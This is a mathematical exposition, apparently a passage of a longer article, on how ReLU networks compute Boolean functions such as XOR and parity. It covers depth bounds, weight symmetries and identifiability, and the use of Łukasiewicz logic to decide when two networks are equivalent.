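| Network | Hidden layers | Hidden units | Hidden units for 1,024 bits | Output at (1, ½, ½, 0) | Output at (½, ½, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1 | 4 | 1,024 | 0 | 1 |
| One unit per true row | 1 | 8 | 2^1023 | 0 | 0 |
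| Tree of XORs | 2 | 6 | 2,046 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated tent map | 2 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

These four networks compute three different functions on the solid cube, where each input can take any value from 0 to 1. The counting and tent networks have identical outputs there, which follow the same zigzag as s increases, but they have different depths and share only some of their steps. Both compute ReLU(s) and ReLU(s − 2), which the tent network does in its first layer, scaled down by a factor of four. The counting network's other two units become active when s passes 1 and 3, whereas the tent network's second layer has a unit that is active only between those two points.

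Regrouping the inputs to XOR doesn't change its truth table, but it can change the tree's output at non-Boolean inputs. If the tree pairs x₁ with x₄ and x₂ with x₃, its output at (1, ½, ½, 0) changes from 1 to 0. With the original grouping, the output there also becomes 0 if we replace A with network B's version of XOR, the distance between u and v.

In an intermediate design, Ghoukasian and Kratsios split the bits into groups, compute each group's parity by counting, and then combine the results the same way. For 1,024 bits in groups of 32, this takes two hidden layers and 1,056 units. Smaller groups add layers, and groups of two give the tree of XORs, which has ten hidden layers.

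### Choosing the smallest

With so many candidates, one might hope that the smallest formula or network would be unique. A function of three bits shows that it need not be. "Not all three equal" is 0 at 000 and 111 and 1 at the other six corners. Two of its formulas are

(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT z) OR (z AND NOT x)

(y AND NOT x) OR (z AND NOT y) OR (x AND NOT z)

No DNF for this function is shorter than these two. The six true corners form a ring, 100, 101, 001, 011, 010, 110 and back to 100, in which neighbours differ in one bit. An AND with only one literal (a variable or negated variable) would also cover 000 or 111, where the function is false. Each AND therefore needs at least two literals, so it covers at most two true corners, which must be neighbours on the ring. Covering all six takes at least three ANDs, and three are enough only if they split the ring into three separate pairs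 of neighbours. There are two ways to do this, which give the two formulas.

Bates shows how to compile a DNF with m ANDs into three layers. The first computes the ANDs, the second computes the NOR of the results, and the third negates that. If no two ANDs can be true at once, adding them up already gives OR, and two layers are enough. The three ANDs in each formula here cover separate pairs of corners, so the shorter method applies:

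ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − z) + ReLU(z − x)

ReLU(y − x) + ReLU(z − y) + ReLU(x − z)

These networks agree everywhere, including outside the cube. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, subtracting the second from the first leaves (x − y) + (y − z) + (z − x), which is 0. Both compute the largest of the three inputs minus the smallest. Yet on input 100, the first network detects "x and not y", while the second detects "x and not z". Swapping x and y turns either network into the other, so size, or any other measure that treats the inputs alike, can't determine which one to prefer.

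Neither has the fewest units. With s = x + y + z, two units are enough:

1 − ReLU(1 − s) − ReLU(s − 2)

This network corresponds to "not (none or all)" and differs from the two networks above between the corners. At (½, ½, ½) it outputs 1, while they output 0. A single unit can't compute this truth table, because setting z equal to y would then give a one-unit network for XOR, which is impossible.

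Even among two-unit networks, there are infinitely many with different functions on the solid cube. For any k of at least 1,

1 − ReLU(1 − ks) − ReLU(ks − 3k + 1)

has the right truth table, and k = 1 gives the network above. At (½, 0, 0), the output is ½ for k = 1 but 1 for k = 2.

Which network is smallest also depends on whether one counts units or parameters. The two-unit network has 11 non-zero weights and biases, while the three-unit networks have 9 each. The number of units needed also depends on whether an affine layer follows the last ReLU. Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that one ReLU unit cannot compute OR if its output is the final answer. To give 0 at 00, its bias b can't be positive, and to give 1 when exactly one bit is 1, each weight must be 1 − b. With both bits set, the unit then outputs 2 − b, which is at least 2. If an affine layer follows, one unit is enough, as in 1 −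 ReLU(1 − x − y).

An affine output layer doesn't reduce the number of units XOR needs, because the first section's proof that one unit is not enough holds for any output weight and constant. The minimum is two units, which networks A, B and C from that section all achieve. B is the simplest of the three if we count non-zero weights and biases (6, against 7 for A and 9 for C), but that count doesn't predict which of them a trained network will resemble.

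### A unique form, and the cost of a short one

Each truth table has exactly one full DNF, apart from order. This is the formula that the first section built row by row, with every variable in every AND, and it is the best-known kind of formula that is unique for each table. No two of its ANDs can be true at once, so Bates's shorter method compiles it to a network with one hidden layer. That network is the lookup network without the units for false rows.

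The full DNF can be exponentially longer than necessary. For the OR of 20 bits, it has 1,048,575 ANDs of 20 literals each, while the ordinary formula uses each bit once. For the parity of n bits, no DNF is shorter than the full one. If an AND left out a variable, flipping that variable would keep the AND true but change the parity. Every AND must therefore contain all n variables, which makes it true on only one row, so the DNF needs one AND for each of parity's 2^(n − 1) true rows. Parity does have short formulas, such as a chain of XORs, but they aren't DNFs.

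Another unique form, the Blake canonical form, is the OR of every AND that implies the function and would no longer do so if any literal were removed. For "not all three equal", it contains all six two-literal ANDs, so it includes all the ANDs from both of the shortest DNFs. Each true corner makes two of the six ANDs true, so half the sum of their units gives the right output. This third network also computes the largest input minus the smallest.

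Finding a shortest formula is harder than writing down a unique one. In *The Complexity of Boolean Formula Minimization*, Buchfuhrer and Umans (2008) proved that the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class one level above NP. For problems in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Checking a proposed shorter formula also requires showing that it agrees with the original on all 2^n inputs, and no fast general method is known for that. Completeness here means that a fast method for minimising formulas could be called repeatedly to solve any other problem in Σ₂ᵖ quickly (a "Turing reduction"). Completeness for DNFs was proved in 1998, and Buchfuhrer and Umans extended the result to formulas with any fixed number of levels from three up and to formulas with no limit on levels.

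There is a similar obstacle to finding the smallest network. A formula that is never true compiles to a network that outputs 0 at every corner, and the smallest network with that truth table has no hidden units. A fast method for finding smallest networks would therefore also solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula can be true.

### How much depth bits require

Some of the networks above are deep because their formulas are nested, but no Boolean function needs more than depth 2 just to be computable. According to *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026), two hidden layers also suffice for exact ReLU representation on real inputs. In an older construction, which Yang and colleagues cite, the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of flat pieces.

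These results assume that units have biases. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2020), in *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable*, note that an n-layer ReLU network without biases can compute any Boolean function of n inputs that take the values −1 and 1. One hidden layer without biases is not always enough. For example, it cannot compute the parity of three inputs. Flipping the sign of all inputs flips the sign of every hidden unit's weighted sum t, and ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. So for a network f with one hidden layer and no biases, f(x) − f(−x) is a weighted sum of the inputs. Parity can be written as the product of the three inputs, so if f computed it, the difference would be twice that product, which no weighted sum equals for all eight input combinations.

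With biases, depth matters because it can save units. A padded layer can be folded away without widening the network, but the tent network's layers can't, and merging them into one can take many more units. Along the straight line from the all-zeros corner to the all-ones corner, the tent network for 1,024 bits has 1,023 creases, the points where the output's slope changes. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one crease to any line. Such a network therefore needs at least 1,023 hidden units to compute the same function on the solid cube, while the tent network has 20 in ten layers.

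This argument depends on points between the corners. The line passes through only two corners, and a network that only has to match the truth table can output different values elsewhere on the line. Proofs that depth is necessary are therefore much harder to find for binary inputs.

Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, have such a proof for networks that take bits and output real numbers. Their function multiplies together √2 if the first bit is 1, √3 if the second is, √5 if the third is, and so on through the primes. For three bits, the eight outputs are 1, √2, √3, √5, √6, √10, √15 and √30. A deep, narrow network computes the product one bit at a time. If a is the product so far, x the next bit and p its prime, the next value is

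ReLU(a − Mx) + ReLU(√p·a − M(1 − x))

where M is a large constant. When x is 0, M switches off the second term and leaves a. When x is 1, it switches off the first and leaves √p·a. The whole network has n + 1 layers of constant width.

Krishnan and Mossel count paths to show that shallow networks must be wide. A path runs from an input bit or a bias through one unit in each layer to the output, and the product of the weights along it is a fixed number. For any input, the network's output is the sum of these products over the paths that start from a 1 or a bias and pass only through active units. All 2^n outputs are therefore sums of numbers from one fixed list. These outputs are square roots that are independent, meaning none of them is a sum of rational multiples of the others. A list of k numbers has at most k independent sums, so the network needs at least 2^n paths. A network with d layers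 of width w has on the order of w^d paths, so at depth 3 the width must grow at least as fast as 2^(n/3).

The proof needs outputs that are exact to infinitely many digits. Krishnan and Mossel point out that threshold circuits of constant depth can compute the first N binary digits of the product, with a size polynomial in n and N. (A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a given level, and 0 otherwise.)

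For outputs of 0 and 1, a comparable result is out of reach for now. If z is a whole number, ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is 1 when z is at least 0 and 0 when z is negative. Two ReLU units can therefore replace a threshold gate, and a threshold circuit becomes a ReLU network about twice as deep. A proof that a specific Boolean function needs ever more layers as n grows, when the width and the number of digits in the weights stay polynomial in n, would also prove that no threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size compute the function. Finding such a function is a long-standing open problem in circuit complexity.

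According to Krishnan and Mossel, researchers have so far separated only depth two from depth three for Boolean functions with threshold or ReLU gates. In 2016, Kane and Williams gave the first proof that a specific function needs more than a linear number of gates in a depth-two threshold circuit, but their bound grows only as roughly n^1.5. Folding can show that a layer in a trained network is padding, but nobody can yet prove that a polynomial-size network for a specific Boolean function needs, say, ten layers.

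## Different weights in a network of fixed shape

XOR networks A, B and C have the same shape: two inputs, two hidden units and one output. They differ only in their nine weights and biases, and infinitely many other settings also compute XOR. Two networks of the same shape that agree on the whole plane usually have the same weights, apart from two kinds of change that don't affect the output. The weights can differ much more if the networks agree only at the four corners, where both inputs are 0 or 1.

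### Reordering and rescaling

Reordering the units in a hidden layer doesn't change the network's output, as long as each unit keeps its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. The next layer still adds up the same terms.

Rescaling, which the first section applied to one unit of A, works for any unit and any factor c > 0. It multiplies the incoming weights and bias by c and divides the outgoing weights by c, and the two changes cancel because ReLU(ct) = c ReLU(t). The factor has to be positive, because ReLU(−t) is not −ReLU(t).

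Each unit in a layer has one free scale factor, and a layer's d units can be arranged in d! orders (fewer if some units are identical). For a network with several layers, the total number of scale factors is the sum over the layers, and the total number of orders is the product. Two hidden layers of ten units each therefore have 20 free scale factors and (10!)² orders, about 1.3 × 10^13. The XOR networks have two free scale factors and two orders.

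In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) use these counts to measure how many different functions a network shape can compute. They bound the number of functions needed to approximate all the others to within ε when the weights are bounded. For a network with S parameters, a direct count gives a bound that grows like ε^(−S). Accounting for rescaling reduces this to ε^(−(S − H)), where H is the number of hidden units, and accounting for reordering divides the bound by the number of orders. For the XOR shape, rescaling changes the growth from ε^(−9) to ε^(−7), and reordering halves the bound.

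Deng and colleagues also prove that reordering and rescaling are the only very smooth ("quasianalytic") maps of the whole weight space that preserve the function. Their result does not rule out other changes that preserve the function only for particular weights.

### Hidden symmetries

*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) calls these extra changes hidden symmetries and describes four ways they arise. In the simplest, a unit stays dead when its weights change slightly.

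Another is a pair of units in consecutive layers that are never active together. Take

ReLU(ReLU(y − x) + w ReLU(x − y) − ½)

for any w ≤ 0. Where x is larger than y, the outer unit is off. Elsewhere, the unit that w multiplies is off. So w never affects the output.

A later ReLU can also remove a bend made by an earlier one. In ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1), the inner unit bends at x = 0, but the outer unit is active only when x > 1. More generally, ReLU(ReLU(x + t) − 1 − t) computes the same function, ReLU(x − 1), for every t ≥ −1, although its inner unit bends at x = −t.

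Finally, a hidden layer's outputs may fill only part of the space available to them. Network A's hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x + y) and h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1). If another layer followed, the units ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 2) and ReLU(2h₁ − 3) would compute the same function of x and y, because h₂ = h₁ − 1 wherever either new unit is active.

To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues measured functional dimension, the number of independent ways that small weight changes can change the function. For each network shape, they drew 5,000 random weight settings and computed how the outputs at many random inputs responded to changes in each weight. When the input was as wide as the hidden layers, 25% of settings for networks with three hidden layers had the maximum possible dimension at width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. With five hidden layers, the shares were 1%, 3% and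 5%. These shares may be too low, since more test inputs can only raise the measured dimension, but they fall sharply with depth.

### When the function fixes the weights

Some networks have identifiable weights, meaning that the network's outputs on all real inputs determine every weight, up to reordering units and rescaling their weights. The proofs rely on creases, the places in input space where a unit switches on or off. A crease from the first hidden layer is straight, but one from a later layer bends where it crosses a crease from an earlier layer, so the shape of the function can show which unit comes first.

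In 2020, Rolnick and Kording used this to reconstruct networks from their functions. Their method requires every crease of one layer to cross every crease of the next, and every change in the pattern of active units to change the slope of the output. The same year, Phuong and Lampert proved that if no layer is wider than the one before it, some networks of that shape have no hidden symmetries. Grigsby and colleagues proved the same for shapes whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input.

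One lemma behind that last result turned out to be too strong. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives a counterexample with two inputs and three hidden units:

ReLU(x + y − 2) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1) − 6

ReLU(2 − x − y) + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(y + 1) − 10

Each unit in the second network applies ReLU to the negative of the input used by a unit in the first. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, subtracting the second network from the first gives (x + y − 2) + (−x − 1) + (−y − 1) + 4, which is 0. The networks therefore agree on the whole plane, but reordering or rescaling the units cannot turn one into the other.

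Ramakrishnan proves that for networks with one hidden layer, every symmetry either comes from this identity or is an obvious one, such as reordering units, rescaling them or merging those that share a crease. The identity applies only when the incoming weights of some group of units, each multiplied by its unit's outgoing weight, sum to zero, as (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) do here. An arbitrarily small change to the weights can remove this coincidence, so identifiable settings are dense in weight space.

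Network A has no such coincidence. Its two units contribute (1, 1) and (−2, −2), so both contributions and their sum are nonzero, and its creases lie on different lines. Any network of the same shape that computes the same function as A on the whole plane therefore has the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling the units.

For deeper networks, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that a shape has an open set of identifiable weights if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two. Because the set is open, any small enough change to a weight setting in it gives another identifiable setting. The "most" in the title refers to shapes, not to the weight settings of a given shape.

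Their theorem doesn't restrict how the widths change from layer to layer, and its proof rules out cancellations like Ramakrishnan's, so it also proves the conclusion of Grigsby and colleagues for inputs with at least two coordinates. However, Grillo and Montúfar also construct open sets of weights with hidden symmetries in networks whose functions no narrower network of the same depth can compute. Removing unnecessary units therefore doesn't always make the weights identifiable.

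Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, give an exact test for networks with two hidden layers. (They count the output as a layer.) The first hidden layer must have at least two units and be no wider than the input, and the weights must be generic, which excludes coincidences such as parallel creases. Under these conditions, the weights fail to be identifiable exactly when at least one of the following holds for the weights and biases entering the second hidden layer:

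- Some unit has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias. It is dead, because the first layer's outputs are never negative.
- Some unit has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias. It is always active.
- One first-layer unit has positive weights to all second-layer units, and all the other weights and biases are negative. The second layer then hides that unit's crease, as in ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1).

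Whether a setting meets any of the three conditions depends only on the signs of these weights and biases. With two units in each hidden layer, there are six such numbers and 64 possible sign patterns, 34 of which avoid all three conditions. If all sign patterns are equally likely, about 53% of settings are identifiable. With ten units in each layer, the bounds that Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove imply that the share is around 99%.

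Applying the test to each pair of consecutive layers isn't enough to show that a deeper network is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct deeper networks that aren't identifiable even though every pair of consecutive layers is.

### Why these theorems don't settle the Boolean case

All of these results assume that two networks agree on a continuum of inputs, in most cases the whole space. This makes it possible to locate a crease, which requires comparing the slopes at nearby inputs on its two sides. A truth table gives the outputs only at isolated points, so a crease can move between them without changing any of the listed values.

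The same gap appears in the count of dimensions. Grillo and Montúfar prove that for the shapes in their theorem, the functional dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. For the XOR shape that is 9 − 2 = 7, so small parameter changes other than rescalings change the function. But the definition allows as many test inputs as necessary, chosen freely. The four corners alone give only four outputs, so small changes to the nine parameters can change them in at most four independent ways.

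Less is known about binary inputs in general. Grillo and Montúfar note that even for networks with one hidden layer and output weights of 1, the dimension on binary inputs is "only partially understood". One can work out the dimension for XOR by hand.

### Nine parameters and four equations

Write the network as

r ReLU(a₁x + a₂y + β) + q ReLU(ux + vy + b) + c

which has nine parameters. Suppose that the first unit's input is never negative at the corners, and that the second unit is active only at (1, 1). The truth table of XOR then gives four equations:

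rβ + c = 0

r(a₁ + β) + c = 1

r(a₂ + β) + c = 1

r(a₁ + a₂ + β) + q(u + v + b) + c = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the second and third gives ra₁ = ra₂ = 1. So a₁ and a₂ are equal. Call their common value α. Then r = 1/α and c = −β/α. With p = u + v + b, the last equation becomes 2 + qp = 0, so q = −2/p. The four equations fix a₂, r, c and q in terms of the other five numbers:

(1/α) ReLU(αx + αy + β) − (2/p) ReLU(ux + vy + b) − β/α

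This computes XOR whenever α > 0, β ≥ 0 and p > 0, and b, u + b and v + b are all at most 0. Network A is the case α = 1, β = 0, u = v = 1 and b = −1. A less tidy member has α = 2, β = 3, u = 5, v = 4 and b = −6. Then p = 3, and the network is

½ ReLU(2x + 2y + 3) − ⅔ ReLU(5x + 4y − 6) − 3/2

| Input (x, y) | 2x + 2y + 3 | 5x + 4y − 6 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | −6 | 3/2 − 0 − 3/2 = 0 |
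| (0, 1) | 5 | −2 | 5/2 − 0 − 3/2 = 1 |
| (1, 0) | 5 | −1 | 5/2 − 0 − 3/2 = 1 |
| (1, 1) | 7 | 3 | 7/2 − 2 − 3/2 = 0 |

Rescaling accounts for two of the five dimensions. Multiplying α and β by the same positive number rescales the first unit, and multiplying u, v and b by the same positive number rescales the second.

The ratio β/α is a third dimension. It doesn't affect the network's output on the solid square, because the first unit is always active there and contributes x + y after the constant −β/α cancels its bias. The ratio affects the output only where x + y is negative enough to switch that unit off.

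The last two dimensions come from moving the second unit's crease. The crease can be any line with (1, 1) on one side and the other three corners on the other side or on the line itself. Such a line crosses the top and right edges of the square, and the two crossing points can vary independently. The line runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in network A and from (0.4, 1) to (1, 0.25) in the example. Moving it changes the output between the corners. At (½, 1), network A outputs ½ and the example outputs about 1.17.

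The always-active unit also allows a jump to quite different weights. Reversing A's second unit changes the output by a multiple of x + y − 1, and the first unit and the final bias can make up the difference:

2 − ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(1 − x − y)

This equals A wherever x + y is at least 0, including the whole solid square. But it contains NOR where A contains AND. Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe such reversals for layers with non-negative inputs, where the always-active units compensate for the change.

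### More freedom than the count suggests

Subtracting four equations from nine parameters gives the right dimension for this family because the four equations are independent. Around network B they are not. One of B's units is active only at (1, 0) and the other only at (0, 1), so the equations for (0, 0) and (1, 1) both reduce to c = 0. That leaves three different equations and six dimensions. One member of B's family is

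ReLU(x − 2y) + ½ ReLU(3y − 4x − 1)

which gives 0, 1, 1, 0 as required. Network C also has six dimensions, because neither of its units is active at (0, 1) or (1, 0), and both equations there say that c = 1.

Some freedom can remain even when the equations far outnumber the parameters. A network with n inputs, one hidden layer of d units and one output has d(n + 2) + 1 parameters. The counting network for the parity of ten bits has ten hidden units, so it has 121 parameters for 1,024 equations. Its last unit can still change by more than rescaling. If s is the sum of the bits, −4 ReLU(s − 9.5) can replace −2 ReLU(s − 9). The two expressions agree at every corner, although they differ for s between 9 and 10, where no corner's sum lies. The last unit is active only at the corner where all ten bits are 1, so its ten incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight enter only one equation. At the other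 corners, the incoming weights and bias only have to keep the unit off.

### When only the side of ½ matters

The equations above require outputs of exactly 0 and 1. In practice, a classifier's output often only has to be on the correct side of a threshold such as ½. The four equations then become four inequalities, and each parameter can usually vary within some range without violating them.

Network A keeps its truth table when all nine of its parameters change at once, provided none changes by more than 0.038. If each parameter changes by at most ε, the output at (1, 1) can rise from 0 to as much as 13ε, and as ε grows, this is the first output that can reach ½.

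The table shows how the freedom around A's family grows as the requirement weakens.

| Requirement | Free dimensions | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to A on the whole plane | 2 | The scale of each unit |
| Equal to A on the solid square | 3 | Also β/α |
| Exactly 0, 1, 1, 0 at the corners | 5 | Also both ends of the second unit's crease |
| On the correct side of ½ at the corners | 9 | Every weight and bias, within limits |

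If any positive output means "yes", A's output of 0 at (0, 0) is exactly at the threshold, so any increase in the final bias makes the answer there wrong.

Networks in the same family can also have very different margins. For instance,

ReLU(x + y) − 2000 ReLU(x + y − 1.999)

computes XOR exactly at the corners, just as A does. But lowering the second unit's bias by 0.0003 raises the output at (1, 1) from 0 to 0.6, and the network then computes OR.

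## When one network can be rewritten into another

Padding, compiling a different formula for the same function, reordering units and rescaling weights all change a network without changing its function, but this list may be incomplete. For switching circuits, the rules of Boolean algebra are a complete list, because they can turn any circuit into any other that computes the same function. In 2026, Zhang and Bölcskei proved a similar result for ReLU networks, using a logic whose truth values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

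### Shannon's circuits

In a relay circuit, two parts in series conduct only if both do (AND), and two parts in parallel conduct if at least one does (OR). A circuit made of such connections therefore has a formula, and every formula describes a circuit. In his master's thesis, Shannon (1937) noted that the algebra of these formulas yields any number of circuits equivalent to a given one. The published version is Shannon (1938), *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits*.

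Zhang and Bölcskei give an example with five switches:

z AND ((y AND NOT x) OR (NOT x AND y))

The order of terms in an AND doesn't matter, so the two halves of the OR are the same. Since "p OR p" equals p, the expression reduces to "z AND y AND NOT x", which needs only three switches.

The rules of Boolean algebra are also enough to turn any circuit into any equivalent one. They can rewrite every formula into its full DNF, which the truth table determines up to the order of terms. Since every rule works in both directions, we can rewrite the first circuit's formula into its full DNF, reorder the terms, and then reverse the steps that take the second formula to its full DNF. Two circuits therefore compute the same function exactly when Boolean algebra can turn one formula into the other.

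### Łukasiewicz logic

Boolean algebra covers only the corners. For the solid cube, Zhang and Bölcskei use Łukasiewicz logic, which replaces OR, AND and NOT with

x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y)

x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1)

¬x = 1 − x

These are the gates from the first section in another notation. If x is 0.7 and y is 0.6, then x ⊕ y is 1 and x ⊙ y is 0.3.

Many Boolean rules still hold. Order and brackets don't matter within a chain of ⊕ or a chain of ⊙, double negations cancel, and x ⊕ ¬x is always 1. De Morgan's laws hold too: ¬(x ⊕ y) = ¬x ⊙ ¬y and ¬(x ⊙ y) = ¬x ⊕ ¬y. A less familiar rule is

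(x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x

where both sides equal the larger of x and y. These rules, their mirror images with ⊕ and ⊙ exchanged, and a few rules about 0 and 1 are the MV axioms (MV stands for "many-valued").

The rule x ⊕ x = x fails, because 0.3 ⊕ 0.3 is 0.6. The distributive rule, x ⊙ (y ⊕ z) = (x ⊙ y) ⊕ (x ⊙ z), also fails, which is why the two compiled networks for "x AND (y OR z)" in an earlier section differed at the centre of the cube. The distributive rule implies the first, since setting y and z to 1 gives x = x ⊕ x. Conversely, adding x ⊕ x = x to the MV axioms gives Boolean algebra, which includes the distributive rule.

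Two theorems from the 1950s connect this logic to networks. McNaughton's theorem shows that a function from the solid cube to the interval from 0 to 1 has a Łukasiewicz formula exactly when it is continuous and made of finitely many linear pieces, each with integer slopes and an integer constant. ReLU networks with integer weights and biases, and with outputs between 0 and 1 on the cube, compute exactly the same functions.

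If two Łukasiewicz formulas have the same value at every point of the solid cube, then finitely many applications of the MV axioms turn one into the other (Chang's theorem). The Boolean proof doesn't work here because it relies on a finite truth table, and the cube has infinitely many points.

### From a network to a formula

Zhang and Bölcskei extract a formula from each network, derive one formula from the other, and construct a network from the result.

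Extraction first replaces each ReLU with one or more clipped units, which compute clip(t) = min(1, max(0, t)). If a unit's input never exceeds 1, then ReLU(t) = clip(t). If it can reach 2, then ReLU(t) = clip(t) + clip(t − 1), and larger inputs need more terms. Two rules then turn each clipped unit into a formula, where f is the unit's weighted sum plus bias:

clip(f) = (clip(f − x) ⊕ x) ⊙ clip(f − x + 1)

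clip(f) = ¬clip(1 − f)

The first rule lowers the weight of x by 1, so it applies when that weight is positive. The second rule reverses the signs when that weight is negative. Repeating them eventually removes every variable from inside the clips.

Network A computes XOR as ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1). The input to its first unit can reach 2, so that unit becomes clip(x + y) + clip(x + y − 1). The second becomes clip(x + y − 1). The first rule gives

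clip(x + y) = (clip(y) ⊕ x) ⊙ clip(y + 1) = (y ⊕ x) ⊙ 1 = x ⊕ y

clip(x + y − 1) = (clip(y − 1) ⊕ x) ⊙ clip(y) = (0 ⊕ x) ⊙ y = x ⊙ y

Multiplying each of these by its output weight and adding the results gives (x ⊕ y) − (x ⊙ y). For any p and q between 0 and 1, clip(p − q) is p ⊙ ¬q, which gives the formula for A in the table. The same method works for B, which is ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x), and for C, which is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) − ReLU(x + y − 1).

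| Network | Formula |
|---|---|
| A | (x ⊕ y) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ y) |
| B | (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ (¬x ⊙ y) |
| C | ¬((¬x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ (x ⊙ y)) |

These formulas match the readings of the three networks in the first section, but the formula for A is shorter than the one the algorithm produces. The algorithm doesn't merge the two copies of clip(x + y − 1), and variables appear 18 times in its formula for A instead of 4. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024) prove that variables appear at most 2^m − 1 times in the formula for a single clipped unit, where m is the sum of the absolute values of the unit's weights. For a unit that adds ten bits, that limit is 1,023.

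### Deriving A from C, and B from A

De Morgan's laws and double negation lead from C to A:

¬((¬x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ (x ⊙ y))

= ¬(¬x ⊙ ¬y) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ y)

= (¬¬x ⊕ ¬¬y) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ y)

= (x ⊕ y) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ y)

Every step applies an MV axiom, so the value stays the same at every point of the solid square, which fits the earlier finding that A and C agree there.

No such derivation connects A to B. At (½, ½), A outputs 1 and B outputs 0, and the MV axioms never change a formula's value at any point of the square. With the extra axiom x ⊕ x = x, distribution becomes available:

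(x ⊕ y) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ y)

= (x ⊕ y) ⊙ (¬x ⊕ ¬y)

= (x ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ (y ⊙ ¬y)

= (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ (¬x ⊙ y)

The last step drops x ⊙ ¬x and y ⊙ ¬y, which are always 0. At (½, ½), the first two lines equal 1 and the last two equal 0, so the distribution step changes the function. All four lines agree at the corners.

Zhang and Bölcskei's main theorem shows that this correspondence is general. It applies to networks that have integer weights and biases, have outputs between 0 and 1 on the solid cube, and meet a condition called non-degeneracy (explained below). Two such networks agree on the solid cube exactly when the MV axioms can turn the formula extracted from one into the formula extracted from the other. A companion theorem shows that they agree at the corners, and so have the same truth table, exactly when their formulas can be turned into each other using the MV axioms plus x ⊕ x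 = x, which together define Boolean algebra.

Other senses of agreement fall between these two. If the inputs can only be 0, ½ or 1, the extra axiom is x ⊕ x ⊕ x = x ⊕ x. The two sides are min(1, 3x) and min(1, 2x), which agree at those three values but not at ¼, where they are ¾ and ½. Finer grids have their own extra axioms.

| Where the networks agree | Axioms needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Solid cube | MV axioms | A and C |
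| Grid of 0, ½ and 1 | Also x ⊕ x ⊕ x = x ⊕ x | min(1, 2x) and min(1, 3x) |
| Corners | Also x ⊕ x = x | A and B |

Zhang and Bölcskei suggest using such grids to measure how closely two networks agree. A grid with steps of 1/2^b corresponds to fixed-point arithmetic with b bits after the point. A and B agree only on the coarsest grid, b = 0, because they differ at ½.

Fractional weights need a richer logic, which adds division of a truth value by a whole number for rational weights and multiplication by any number from 0 to 1 for real weights. Each extension has its own completeness theorem, so the result for the solid cube still holds. The extra axioms include rescaling, which lets the theorem connect A to ReLU(x + y) − ½ ReLU(4x + 4y − 4). The version for real weights also works on any other box of inputs if we shift and scale the inputs and outputs. The corner theorem covers only integer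 weights, and none of these theorems covers the whole plane.

### What the axioms do to a network

The MV axioms include changes that the earlier sections described separately. Exchanging the terms of an ⊕ or ⊙ corresponds to reordering units, and the rules for 0 and 1 remove units that compute constants. Brackets are different. Written as networks, x ⊙ (y ⊙ z) = (x ⊙ y) ⊙ z becomes

ReLU(x + ReLU(y + z − 1) − 1) = ReLU(ReLU(x + y − 1) + z − 1)

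This regrouping changes several layers at once. Zhang and Bölcskei call it a deep symmetry because no sequence of changes within single layers produces it. The rule for the larger of two numbers is another. By contrast, pseudo-deep nesting, such as the double negation in the section on extra layers, needs only the simpler axioms.

### From a formula back to a network

A formula alone isn't enough to recover the network it came from. With the gates from the first section, A's formula compiles to

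ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) − ReLU(x + y − 1))

On the solid square, the outer ReLU never changes its input, so this network is C with a redundant ReLU. This network has none of A's hidden units.

Zhang and Bölcskei therefore keep a substitution graph, a diagram of the network's layers with a formula at each unit. For A, its hidden layer has one unit labelled x ⊕ y and two labelled x ⊙ y. To recover A, construction replaces clip(x + y) with ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x + y − 1). The other two units add 1 and −2 copies of ReLU(x + y − 1), so the total weight of that term is −1 + 1 − 2 = −2, as in the original. For every non-degenerate network in their main theorem, extraction followed by construction returns exactly the same network.

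The graph also keeps apart networks whose formulas are almost identical. On the interval from 0 to 1, the networks

ReLU(ReLU(4x − 3) + ReLU(2x − 1) − 1)

ReLU(3 ReLU(2x − 1) − 2)

both compute max(6x − 5, 0). Each extracted formula is a chain of six copies of x joined by ⊙, and they differ only in their brackets. The hidden structure is quite different: the first network has two units in its first hidden layer, while the second has one unit and uses its output three times.

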